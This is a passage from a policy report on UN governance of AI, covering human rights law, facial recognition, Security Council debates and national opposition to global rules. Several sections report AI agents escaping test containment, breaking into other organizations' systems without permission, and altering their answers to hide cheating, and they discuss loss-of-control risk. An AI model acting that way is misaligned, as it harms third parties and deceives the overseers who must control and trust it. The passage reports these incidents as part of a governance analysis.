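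OHCHR also recommended independent audits, public registers of the AI that governments use, and a right to contest a decision and have a human review it. If a government cannot reduce a system's risks enough, it should ban the system or not use it. The recommendations listed in the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026) include removing legal barriers such as excessive trade-secret claims, which companies can use to keep evidence from people who sue.

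The report covered military and national security uses, which the General Assembly had excluded from the remits of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Human rights bodies can therefore keep examining a system when it moves from a civilian agency to an army, at least in principle.

Governments could apply much of this through their contracts, without new law, but few do. The UN's working group on business and human rights found in 2025 that states were "largely procuring and deploying AI systems without adequate safeguards" (quoted in Sanchez-Graells, *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*).

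### Facial recognition, from right to remedy

Suppose a police force puts cameras in a city square and compares every passing face with a watchlist. This affects the right to privacy, which is protected by Article 12 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021) opens its legal analysis with these provisions. The surveillance also affects freedom of assembly, because people who expect the police to identify them may stay away from a protest.

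Privacy is not absolute, so the police can try to justify the cameras. They need a legal basis, meaning a published law that specifies whom they may look for and where. The cameras must be necessary for a legitimate aim, and they are not necessary if officers with photographs would do as well. The intrusion on everyone who walks past must also be proportionate to the benefit.

If police cameras scan 100,000 people in a day, 20 of whom are on a watchlist, and wrongly flag one in every thousand of the rest, they produce about 100 false alerts. Even if they also catch all 20 wanted people, about five in six alerts are mistakes. If most of the mistakes fall on one ethnic group, the police also have a discrimination problem.

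Due diligence means doing this calculation before buying the system, using independent tests of its error rates for different groups. The force would then consult local people, shorten the watchlist, delete the faces that do not match, and count the actual errors once the cameras were running.

A British case shows what the remedy can look like. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued South Wales Police after its facial recognition cameras scanned crowds he was in. He lost in 2019 but won on appeal in 2020. The Court of Appeal applied the privacy article of the European Convention on Human Rights, which is similar to Article 17. It held that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where, that the force's data protection assessment was deficient, and that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. Bridges got a declaration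 that the police had broken the law. But the court did not find the intrusion disproportionate, and the force later resumed using the technology under revised rules.

People who want police to use facial recognition carefully can count that as a success. But it is closer to a defeat for those who think police should never scan crowds, which is why many rights groups also want outright bans.

### What UN rights bodies did in 2025 and 2026

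Yuval Shany's *Towards a global AI human rights law?* (Institute for Ethics in AI) explains that the Human Rights Council adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, 63/15, without a vote on 6 October 2026. China was a member of the Council at the time, but the United States was not. Under the resolution, every stage of an AI system, from design to use, must comply with international law; states should ban applications that do not respect human rights; and a human should check any decision in which AI plays a part. According to La Télé's *IA : le Conseil des droits de l'homme alerte sur les risques humains* (2026), the Council will debate AI in June 2027, and OHCHR must report within a year.

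The Council reached consensus partly by staying cautious on surveillance. In ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), civil society groups welcomed the recognition of economic and social rights and of environmental harm, but regretted that the text did not sufficiently address AI-enabled surveillance or its effects on freedom of assembly. The gap is unsurprising because consensus required the agreement of governments that run large surveillance programmes.

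In July 2025 the UN Human Rights Council adopted the resolution *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025) without a vote. At the same session, OHCHR presented a report on how technology companies, particularly AI developers, should apply the Guiding Principles, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre.

OHCHR's B-Tech project turns those principles into advice for technology companies. Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026) argued in its account of the project that rights usually enter AI governance too late, after a system has caused harm and reached the courts. Bridges won his case nearly three years after the police first scanned him. In July 2026 B-Tech and the consultancy BSR began writing due diligence tools for the teams that design AI products, with a guide due in early 2027. According to Global Network Initiative's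 *Governing AI Together* (2026), the work concentrates on products that companies build by adapting foundation models. It largely leaves out the companies that train those models.

UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI is more explicit than the Council's resolution on some points. Under it, governments should carry out ethical impact assessments, should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and as a rule should not leave life-and-death decisions to it. UNESCO has since helped dozens of countries assess how ready they are to apply the Recommendation, and its staff discussed lessons from that work in Geneva in July 2026. The United States was not a member of UNESCO in 2021. It rejoined in 2023 and announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

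### The red lines that civil society proposed

Rights groups want governments to settle some cases in advance. In May 2026 the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) asked the Global Dialogue for a standing agenda item on human rights and for recommendations on prohibited practices, or "red lines". After the July session it joined four other coalitions in a collective account, Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which asked the co-chairs to call for bans or moratoria on:

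- biometric mass surveillance
- social scoring that leads to harmful treatment
- manipulative or deceptive design
- AI that enables lethal force
- AI that selects targets without meaningful human control
- AI that meaningfully enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats

The coalitions called the list illustrative and based it on the test that applies to the cameras in the square, under which a use that no government could justify as lawful, necessary or proportionate should be prohibited. They also cited the General Assembly's AI resolution of March 2024 as support for prohibitions, which somewhat overstates what the Assembly did. It asked states and others to "refrain from or cease the use" of systems that cannot comply with human rights law, but left open whether anyone should be legally barred from building them.

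The weapons item also differs from the others. A judge can decide whether a social scoring scheme treats people unfairly by looking at the scheme, but specialists have to test whether a model meaningfully helps someone make a pathogen. The harm also comes through a user whom the developer may never have met. Human rights law gives a strong reason for the ban but no method for deciding which models the ban covers.

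### Common ground with the other camps

Much of this fits the case for development forums, since arguments based on non-discrimination and social rights support many of the demands that the G77 makes in terms of development. The same groups pointed out that people who are offline are also largely missing from the data that developers use to train AI, so connecting them will not by itself make the systems work for them. They asked governments to fund data collection with those people's consent. Cecilia Bailliet, the UN's independent expert on international solidarity, had argued in 2024 that states and companies have duties to strengthen equal access to technology.

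The two camps disagree about whether more AI is good in itself. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, criticized the "techno-developmentalist" assumption that limited access to AI is mainly a deficit to overcome. They wanted governments to ask first who profits and whether the systems work, questions that a finance minister who has just won funding for an AI welfare system might not welcome.

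Human rights bodies share common ground with the security camp on red lines. Volker Türk, the High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Council on 7 September 2026 that advanced AI could pose an "existential risk to humanity" and called for independent checks (Katanich, 2026, *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity*). He wanted the countries that host AI companies, and those in their supply chains, to agree on common limits (Arete News, 2026, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*). Including the supply chain is shrewd because the countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines can put pressure on developers in a way that no human rights committee can.

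Surveillance sets rights advocates against both the development and security camps. A government can present a camera network to donors as modernization and to defence ministries as counter-terrorism, but the same rights test applies in both cases. In June 2026 the UN's special rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights published a position paper on facial recognition in policing and national security. Rights groups also objected to the UN's cybercrime convention, which they feared would help governments share surveillance data across borders.

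The same test would apply to safety measures for frontier AI. Developers may need to monitor conversations to catch users designing weapons, and cloud companies may have to identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power. Some of these measures would probably pass, because their aim is serious and the data collected can be limited. A security body that wants to act quickly might prefer not to have to show that they pass.

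### Vagueness, enforcement and loss of control

Critics say that human rights law is too vague to regulate a technology. Two courts reached opposite results on the same cameras in Cardiff, and engineers cannot write "proportionate" into a specification. Supporters can reply that courts make broad words more precise case by case, and that a new AI treaty would start with equally broad words and no case law. That reply is fair for police cameras, on which judges have been ruling for years, but much weaker for frontier models, on which there are few rulings.

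Weak enforcement is a more serious problem. Council resolutions do not bind states, and the United States has stopped cooperating with the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments examine each other's human rights records. ISHR reported that cost-cutting during the UN's financial crisis had already reduced reporting and resources for about one in four of the Council's thematic experts. Companies can decline to take part, and IHRB's *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* warned that a system with no way to respond when they do would lack credibility.

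Türk answers that national courts do much of the enforcing. UN News (2025) reported that in November 2025 he pointed to recent rulings in Brazil, Britain, the United States, Thailand and Colombia that companies can be held accountable for abuses linked to their operations, supply chains or environmental practices. This works best in countries with independent courts, but the countries with the heaviest surveillance often lack them. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Nikolay Glukhin, a protester whom Moscow police had found and arrested using facial recognition. Russia had already left the European Convention on Human Rights and did not regard the judgment as binding.

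People who worry most about losing control of AI object that human rights cases usually involve a victim, a violation and someone responsible, and often come to court after the harm. That would be too late if a system escaped its developers and did irreversible damage. Rights lawyers can reply that the right to life also requires states to act before harm occurs. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, concluded that a state can violate that right by failing to deal with a reasonably foreseeable threat, even if nobody dies.

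Rights officials have also warned about the danger. The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose 'existential risk'* reported that a spokeswoman for Türk's office cited a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents hacked an open-source platform. A week after his speech, Türk wrote to governments and frontier companies, urging them to act through "multilateral fora" on rules grounded in human rights law, according to The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). But his office does not test frontier models, and human rights law sets no probability of catastrophe at which a government must stop a company from training one.

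## The case for the Security Council: frontier AI as a threat to peace

The Security Council could order a government to stop a company from training a dangerous model, which no UN human rights body can do. Governments and experts who want the Council to take up frontier AI see an AI catastrophe as the kind of emergency for which the UN's founders gave it its powers. Their case covers only the few risks that could do harm on the scale of a war, so it does not require the Council's fifteen member governments to run AI policy as a whole.

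### How a model becomes a threat to peace

Making a biological weapon takes skill as well as materials. Few people have the skill, which has protected everyone else from the larger number who might want to try. A model that can answer a specialist's questions and correct a beginner's mistakes weakens that protection, as it does for attacks on power grids or hospitals. France relied on this argument when it took frontier AI to the Council in September 2026. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France said AI was making dual-use expertise, which can serve peaceful or harmful ends, easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields.

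Developers can lose control of an AI system even when no one is misusing it. AI companies now run models as agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. In the months before the French meeting, agents from leading companies broke out of test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission. These incidents did not cause mass harm, but they were evidence that developers cannot always keep agents within the limits they set. A more capable agent that did the same would be harder to detect and stop.

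An epidemic or malicious code that starts in one country can reach others within days, so even a careful government cannot protect its people just by regulating companies at home. On the day of the Council's meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australian officials had no part in deciding how OpenAI, an American company, tested its agents.

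The UN Charter gives the Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and security. The Council has already found threats to the peace in dangers that involve no invading army, including terrorism and the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In 2014 it did so for the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, which involved no attacker. That is probably the closest parallel to an AI system that escapes its developers. But the Ebola resolution mostly urged states to send help and lift travel restrictions, and required very little of them.

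The last part of the argument is legal force. A country that wanted to attract AI companies could stay out of a treaty, but a Chapter VII decision binds all UN members at once, and the Council can adopt one within days. The argument is legally sound, but adopting such a decision would be politically difficult because the permanent members would have to agree that something their own companies make could threaten the peace.

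### From general concern to frontier risk

Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired it. Most speeches were about AI in general. According to Reuters' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023), Cleverly expected AI to change every aspect of human life, China did not want it to become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. The invited speakers included Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic.

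The United States convened the second meeting in December 2024. According to Digital Watch's *9821st meeting*, Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it, and the discussion again covered both opportunities and risks. Between the formal sessions, members also held Arria-formula meetings, which are informal and do not count as Council meetings. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists one on hate speech and disinformation, which Albania and the United Arab Emirates organized in December 2023, and another in April 2025, at which several members wanted peacekeepers to use AI for early warning.

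South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the third formal meeting on 24 September 2025. It was an open debate, in which states without a seat can also speak, and the discussion went beyond security, with development raised almost as often. The United Nations' official account, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, records leaders discussing drones in Ukraine, cyberattacks on Poland and the shortage of data centres in Africa. Algeria's foreign minister pointed out that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism".

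Two speakers that day came closer to the later agenda. Yoshua Bengio, who later became co-chair of the Scientific Panel, told members that AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and that scientists still did not know how to design systems that would always follow instructions. Greece's prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, urged the Council to rise to the challenge of governing AI, as it had with nuclear weapons. Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, wanted the Council to take a narrower role, leading on rules for AI in armed conflict.

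The Council returned to AI several times in the autumn of 2026. On 2 September members held an informal dialogue on using AI to prevent and resolve conflicts. On 11 September, 25 years after the attacks on New York and Washington, they met on counter-terrorism, and the agenda included militants' use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms, as Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) noted. The meeting on 23 September was the first to deal specifically with the safety of increasingly capable models, including the possibility of people losing control of them.

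This change came partly from the agent incidents, which gave diplomats something concrete to discuss, whereas in 2023 they had only predictions. It also depended on who held the Council's presidency, which rotates every month. The government that holds it usually picks a subject for a high-profile meeting, and France, which held it in September 2026, wanted to discuss frontier risk. The next debate, on 24 November, was about conflict resolution in a time of rapid technological change, and much of it returned to drones, disinformation and targeting.

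### The meeting of 23 September 2026

Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, who chaired the meeting, said governments had once had to regulate the atom and "must now regulate AI in order to make the most of its potential", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He also insisted that AI's abilities should not grow faster than people's capacity to understand and control the risks. He wanted states to write rules together within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI.

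The comparison with nuclear technology supports using the Council as a backstop more than as a regulator. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which states created by treaty in 1957, inspects nuclear sites and reports serious breaches to the Council. The Council imposed sanctions on North Korea and Iran after such reports. AI has no equivalent agency, so at present nobody could bring the Council a verified breach of any agreed rule.

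Four guests spoke before the diplomats: Bengio, OpenAI head Sam Altman, Anthropic head Dario Amodei, and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open AI models. Bengio gave the bluntest account of the summer's incidents. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told ambassadors that agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide cheating. "They took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human," he said. He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour.

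All four guests wanted better reporting of AI incidents. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) has the fullest account of their requests:

- Bengio asked for a common definition of an incident, a shared reporting mechanism, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He also called for governments to license frontier AI.
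- Altman asked for common standards to measure what models can do and how risky they are, and for secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could warn each other of new threats.
- Amodei asked for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common tests for misuse and loss of control, and ways for states to check each other's commitments.
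- Delangue, whose company one of the summer's attacks had hit, suggested that companies should have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did.

Delangue, Amodei and Bengio disagreed about who the danger comes from. Delangue thought the greatest risk was an imbalance of power, both between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else, and he wanted more open-source AI to correct it. His proposal is hard to reconcile with Amodei's fear of biological weapons, because developers keep so little control over open models. Bengio rejected the companies' claim that competition traps them. "The race is not a law of nature," he said, adding that they could slow down if they chose.

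The company chiefs said they would slow down if they had to. Amodei promised to slow down as much as necessary, and Altman said OpenAI had done it before. But ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted that both companies had released new models in the week since their first calls to "pace the frontier". That is a reason to want outside rules even if the executives are sincere. Altman made a democratic argument for such rules in Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), saying that important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

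Very little of what the guests wanted needs the Council's special powers. Engineers in a standards body can agree on what counts as an incident, and governments can set up warning channels between themselves. Licensing needs national laws. The Council's particular contribution would be to oblige reluctant states to pass such laws, but its members disagreed widely about doing so.

Liberia, an elected member, made the clearest claim for the Council's authority. Its ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, argued that technology that affects war, sovereignty and geopolitical stability is "squarely within the purview of the Council", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). He thought the Council should organize a common defence before a disaster happens, but warned against both too much and too little regulation. Liberia has no frontier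 developer to protect, and a failure elsewhere would harm it like any other country.

Britain agreed about the danger but planned to pursue regulation mainly through the G20, the group of major economies, which it will lead in 2027. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, told members that the technology leaders were right and that governments could not ignore them. He promised to make control of AI central to the G20's work and to seek a single set of global standards there. Britain is one of the two permanent members most in favour of regulation, but the G20 has no power to bind anyone. The G20 does bring together the United States, China and India without a veto, but it leaves out Liberia and most of the UN.

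China's ambassador, Fu Cong, objected to major powers seeking "digital hegemony" and to exclusive clubs that force other countries to take sides in technology. He wanted more cooperation on open-source models and said technology companies should submit to public regulation and oversight. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. That description doesn't specify which part of the UN China has in mind, and China could support oversight in principle without voting for binding limits on Chinese laboratories.

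Russia also spoke of keeping AI under human control, but wanted each state to set its own controls. Its deputy ambassador said that any international dialogue should be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus, according to the Chinese-language Xinhua report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). The United States rejected new global governance structures altogether.

### What the Council has adopted

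The Council has adopted no resolution devoted to AI. Security Council Report's 2025 review listed only one Council decision, a presidential statement of 21 October 2024 on science, technology and innovation in general. Switzerland drafted the statement, in which the Council undertook to consider scientific advances more systematically, particularly where they affect peace and security. All fifteen members must accept a presidential statement, but it does not bind states as a Chapter VII resolution does.

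Other texts have come close to the subject. In 2021 the Council recognized technology as a potential "force multiplier" for peacekeeping. At its counter-terrorism meeting of 11 September 2026 it also issued a presidential statement, its first on terrorism in five years. Members had argued over new wording on technology while drafting it. On 31 December 2025 Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international security, which the Stimson Center, an American research institute, welcomed. Slovenia released it on the last day of its term, which suggests that getting all fifteen members to sign would have been hard.

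The Council now has a small forum for the work. An informal group of members' experts on technology, peace and security first met on 18 November 2026, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). A group like this can prepare members for a crisis but cannot make decisions.

António Guterres asked for much more when he addressed the debate six days later. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he called for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods for evaluating and verifying their risks, and work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risk with "credible and independent oversight". He also said companies should answer for their products as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants do. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that he had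 made the same proposal to the General Assembly in September.

Guterres wanted governments to build this framework through the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel, not the Council. He gave the Council a "special duty" to keep competition over new technologies from destabilizing peace. This division of labour is sensible, since the Assembly's bodies include everyone and the Council can act in an emergency. But neither Assembly body can carry out inspections, so the independent oversight would have to come from an institution that does not yet exist.

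*The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict: Aware but Unwired*, a paper from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, examines why so much debate in the Council has led to so little. The five practical gaps it identifies include the Council's lack of regular access to technical experts on AI and its inconsistent attention to AI when it discusses particular countries. The Council's existing mechanisms also struggle to establish who is responsible for harm involving AI, and it has fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as monitoring sanctions.

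The remaining gap, and the most important for frontier AI, is that the Council has not worked out how AI fits under Article 39, where finding a threat to the peace lets it use its Chapter VII powers. The threat might be a successful attack, the publication of a model that could help with one, or a company's decision to train a system it cannot control. Waiting for an attack would lose most of the benefit of prevention, but acting on a training run would mean judging a private company's research on evidence that the company holds.

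The researchers saw no consensus among the permanent members for a new subsidiary body or agenda item on AI, and recommended adapting what already exists, for example through regular briefings. They thought the Council has most of the mechanisms it needs but lacks the political will to use them. They also argued that repeated debate is useful because phrases such as "meaningful human control" can gradually become customary international law, the rules that states follow as a legal duty without signing a treaty. That is plausible for the use of weapons, since governments have been repeating the same phrases about it for years. It is much less likely to produce limits on frontier models in time while the government with the most advanced developers objects at every meeting.

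### The veto, the missing states and the charge of encroachment

The veto is the most serious objection, because Washington and Beijing could each block limits on their own companies. Even a presidential statement would need both to agree. Supporters cannot count on the other permanent members either, as Russia wants national controls. A binding resolution on frontier development would fail if governments kept to the positions they took in September 2026.

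Supporters can answer that every other route also needs Washington and Beijing. Without them, a treaty would leave out the developers that matter, and an Assembly resolution would only be advisory. If the two governments ever built on their narrow 2026 deal on AI incidents, the Council could extend the rules they agreed on to every other country in a single vote, which is a real advantage over a treaty. It would therefore be much better at spreading an agreement between the great powers than at restraining them.

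The 178 UN members without a seat would then have to obey rules they had not voted on. They would still have some influence, because the five permanent members need at least four elected members to reach nine votes, and any seven Council members can defeat a draft by withholding support. But neither Africa nor Latin America has a permanent seat. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* called it ironic that a body whose permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945 was debating technology that moves faster than diplomats can agree.

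The format of a Security Council meeting affects whether non-members can speak. In the open debate of 2025, non-members could put their views on record. Australia's foreign minister's *Statement to the UN Security Council Open Debate* (2025), for example, warned that false voices and fabricated images could destabilize societies. France organized the 2026 meeting as a briefing, in which normally only members and invited guests speak, so three company chiefs spoke while most governments did not. Pakistan's foreign minister made a similar complaint at the meeting.

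The charge of encroachment is that the Council would take over other bodies' work. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found members divided over this before that year's debate. Some were wary of treating AI narrowly as a security matter and preferred the General Assembly and specialized forums, to avoid duplication. Russia in particular worried that the Council would prejudge the results of the Assembly's working group on cybersecurity and of the expert discussions on autonomous weapons under the CCW.

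Developing countries have more to fear from governments describing AI as a security threat than from duplication. If the Council found that advanced AI threatened the peace, states that restrict chip exports could cite its decision to defend their controls at the WTO. A finding meant to stop a dangerous laboratory could then make it harder for a university in Dhaka to buy computing power. Supporters can limit this risk by defining the threat narrowly, for instance as AI help with biological weapons, and excluding ordinary civilian use.

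The Assembly's own decisions also weaken the encroachment charge. Resolution 79/325 limits the Panel and the Dialogue to non-military matters, so it is debatable whether they may deal with a civilian model that an armed group has turned into a weapon. The Council's mandate has no such limit.

### Resolutions 1373 and 1540

The Security Council has made general law at least twice, although critics sometimes argue that it exists to deal with particular crises and cannot do so. On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on the United States, it unanimously adopted resolution 1373 under Chapter VII. The resolution ordered every state to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. It named no country and set no end date. Much of its content came from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified by then, so the Council imposed on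 all states rules that few had accepted.

Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004, applied the method to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It has three main parts:

- States must not support non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, that try to obtain these weapons.
- They must pass and enforce laws that prohibit such actors from making, acquiring or using the weapons, and that prohibit others from assisting or financing them.
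- They must control related materials through accounting, physical protection, border checks and export controls.

Both resolutions set up committees of the Council's members, to which states report on the laws they have passed.

These precedents partly answer each objection. The veto did not prevent either resolution, because all five permanent members feared the same outsiders. Resolution 1540 has a savings clause that preserves states' rights and duties under the existing treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and an AI resolution could protect the Global Dialogue in the same way. The excluded states could speak in an open debate before the Council voted on 1540, and more than 180 governments have since reported to the resolution's committee.

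The 2004 debate was contentious, however. The permanent members had negotiated among themselves for months before showing a draft to the ten elected members. India objected to the Council taking on a legislative role. Pakistan, an elected member then as in 2026, argued that the Council was not representative enough to make law for the world, but eventually voted for the resolution. Reporting to the 1540 committee also does not ensure compliance. The committee depends mainly on what governments tell it and cannot punish them, and many poorer states lack the officials to run the controls it asks for.

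Rights advocates have a different reason to be wary of the model. Resolution 1373 did not define terrorism, which left repressive governments free to apply their new laws to opponents. In 2017 the Council went further in resolution 2396, ordering states to collect biometric data, possibly including facial recognition, to identify terrorists. The Council called for this to respect human rights law, but it still created an international duty to carry out a kind of surveillance that rights bodies were trying to restrain. A hurried AI resolution that required companies to monitor their users could also make surveillance an international duty.

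Resolution 1540 is a good model for dealing with the misuse of AI. It already requires states to prohibit terrorists from making biological weapons, whatever tools they use, and to prohibit others from knowingly helping them. A new resolution could also require every state with a frontier developer to make it test its models for weapons knowledge, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Some of this might not need a new resolution, because the "related materials" covered by 1540 include technology on national control lists that could be used to design these weapons. A government that listed a dangerous model could therefore argue that the existing duties apply to that model. Amodei's proposed ban on using AI for biological weapons would be the easiest place to start, because no permanent member wants to defend the practice.

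The precedent of Resolutions 1373 and 1540 fits loss of control much less well. Those resolutions were aimed at terrorists and smugglers, whom every permanent member was glad to see restricted. The danger from loss of control would come from lawful companies that the American and Chinese governments rely on for economic growth and increasingly for defence. To agree to a similar resolution, each government would have to accept limits on its own industry and trust the other to do the same, and the Council has no inspectors who could check.

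## The case against global governance: national rules and direct deals between powers

Washington opposes such a Council resolution, as well as rules from any other UN body. Russia and Argentina also resist global rules for AI, but for different reasons. Russia wants each state to control AI inside its own borders. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, wants states, including his own, to interfere little with AI. The Trump administration wants American officials to decide what American companies may build, and it negotiates with China directly when it sees a need.

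### How the American position changed

In 2024 the United States did more than almost any other government to bring AI to the UN. It led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, and in December Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired a Security Council meeting on AI, which the United Nations listed as a signature event of the American presidency of the Council. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Britain's deputy ambassador, James Kariuki, thanked Blinken for American leadership on AI governance. VOA's *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good* reports that Blinken told members AI could do "enormous good" but could also make cyberattacks more destructive and harder to trace.

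Nine months later, with Donald Trump back in office, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the same Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". He was replying to a debate in which many speakers had asked for formal limits on military AI (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*).

Because the policy changed with a new president, a later one could change it back. The reversal was also smaller than the speeches made it sound. The Biden administration never offered the UN binding authority over American developers. The resolution it led was only a recommendation, and its 2025 chip rule would have restricted exports to most of the world without any UN involvement.

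### Innovation, sovereignty and central control

American officials argue first that regulation would do more harm than good. Xinhua reported that Trump, in his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" and said of the technology, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in". Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that Trump expected AI to be bigger than the industrial revolution and compared people who fear it with those who had warned about global warming. Kratsios told the Council the next day that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, according to 尚 and 谭.

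Opponents of global governance also fear central control. In 2025 Kratsios said that broad overregulation encourages centralization and makes it more likely that people will use AI "for tyranny and conquest", according to the United Nations account of the debate. He did not explain how, but a world regulator able to inspect every laboratory and license every large model would be very powerful, and governments that repress their own citizens would help to run it. The Security Council's 2017 order to collect biometric data is some evidence that global security rules can spread surveillance. But power can also concentrate without a regulator. According to Xinhua, Yoshua Bengio, the Scientific Panel's co-chair, told the Council that concentration of power is one of the three main threats from frontier AI, alongside misuse and loss of control.

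The argument from sovereignty leaves room for national control of AI. Trump said existing American institutions could deal with any risk, according to Perfil's *Trump rechaza llamados a crear una regulación internacional de la IA* (2026). His administration has used them forcefully. Roytburg reported that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the administration stalled the release of the company's Mythos model, and Trump wrote in a post that his administration had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. No UN body could have held up a model's release. But such control depends heavily on the president's judgement, and in the same post Trump called the existential threat a "hoax" and said the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president.

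The administration's objections are not entirely consistent. In February 2026 its diplomats urged the UN to return to its "core missions", including international peace and security. When the Council took up frontier AI that September as a question of peace and security, Kratsios warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation reported. The administration seems to object to international rules on American technology in any forum, and its complaint about the UN's mandate seems secondary.

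### The vote on the Scientific Panel

Almost no other government voted with the United States on 12 February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States had asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly fills many such posts without a vote, and did so for an American and a Mexican inspector at the same meeting.

According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the American delegate objected "with sovereignty in mind" to the Panel "as currently constituted". She told the UN not to regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition in this century. Only Paraguay joined the United States in opposing the list. Ukraine abstained because of one member but supported the Panel itself. Newsday reported that Russia and China voted in favour. Argentina neither opposed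 the list nor abstained, although its president, Javier Milei, is among the UN's harshest critics.

Even allowing for the many states that did not vote, this was a heavy defeat, and the delegate's argument was a poor fit for a body that only summarizes research. The stronger objection concerns what that body might lead to. In his September speech to the Assembly, António Guterres called on governments to build independent oversight of AI risks through the Panel and the Global Dialogue. An American official who feared "drift" in February could cite that speech as evidence.

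Spain's delegate disagreed in the same debate, saying that AI creates an interdependence that calls for frameworks "no State can build by itself". Britain's delegate made a request more useful to anyone worried about the Panel's quality. He or she asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement.

### Russia: control by each state

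Unlike the United States, Russia supports UN discussion of AI and sponsors some of it, but it opposes rules that would apply inside a state without its government's consent. In the Council, its deputy ambassador called for dialogue by consensus, which would let Russia block any text it disliked.

Russia also distrusts the Council as a place to discuss AI, despite its own veto there. According to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, Russia's mission argued that Western countries predominate in the Council and would try to impose a self-interested approach on everyone, at the expense of more inclusive specialized forums. The mission may have had more than resolutions in mind, since Russia can veto those but can't use its veto to stop a country that holds the presidency from inviting American company chiefs to brief the Council, as France had just done.

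In the development forums, by contrast, Russia presents itself as a champion of access to AI. In July 2026 Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov said AI should serve all countries, not a narrow circle of states and corporations, according to *Individual Countries, Companies Must Not Monopolize AI* (2026), from the state-owned outlet Sputnik. When the Second Committee approved Russia's draft on AI and development in November, Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) presented the result as a challenge to Western dominance. The Russian technology site SecurityLab described the draft as an initiative to reduce technological dependence. The draft had 79 supporters, well short of half the UN's members.

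National control appeals to governments that use facial recognition against protesters and do not want foreign judges to review the practice. It also has a respectable defence, since governments answer to their own citizens, at least in democracies, and know local conditions better than diplomats in New York. But neither reason helps much with an AI agent that breaks into computers in another country.

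### Argentina: no rules in advance

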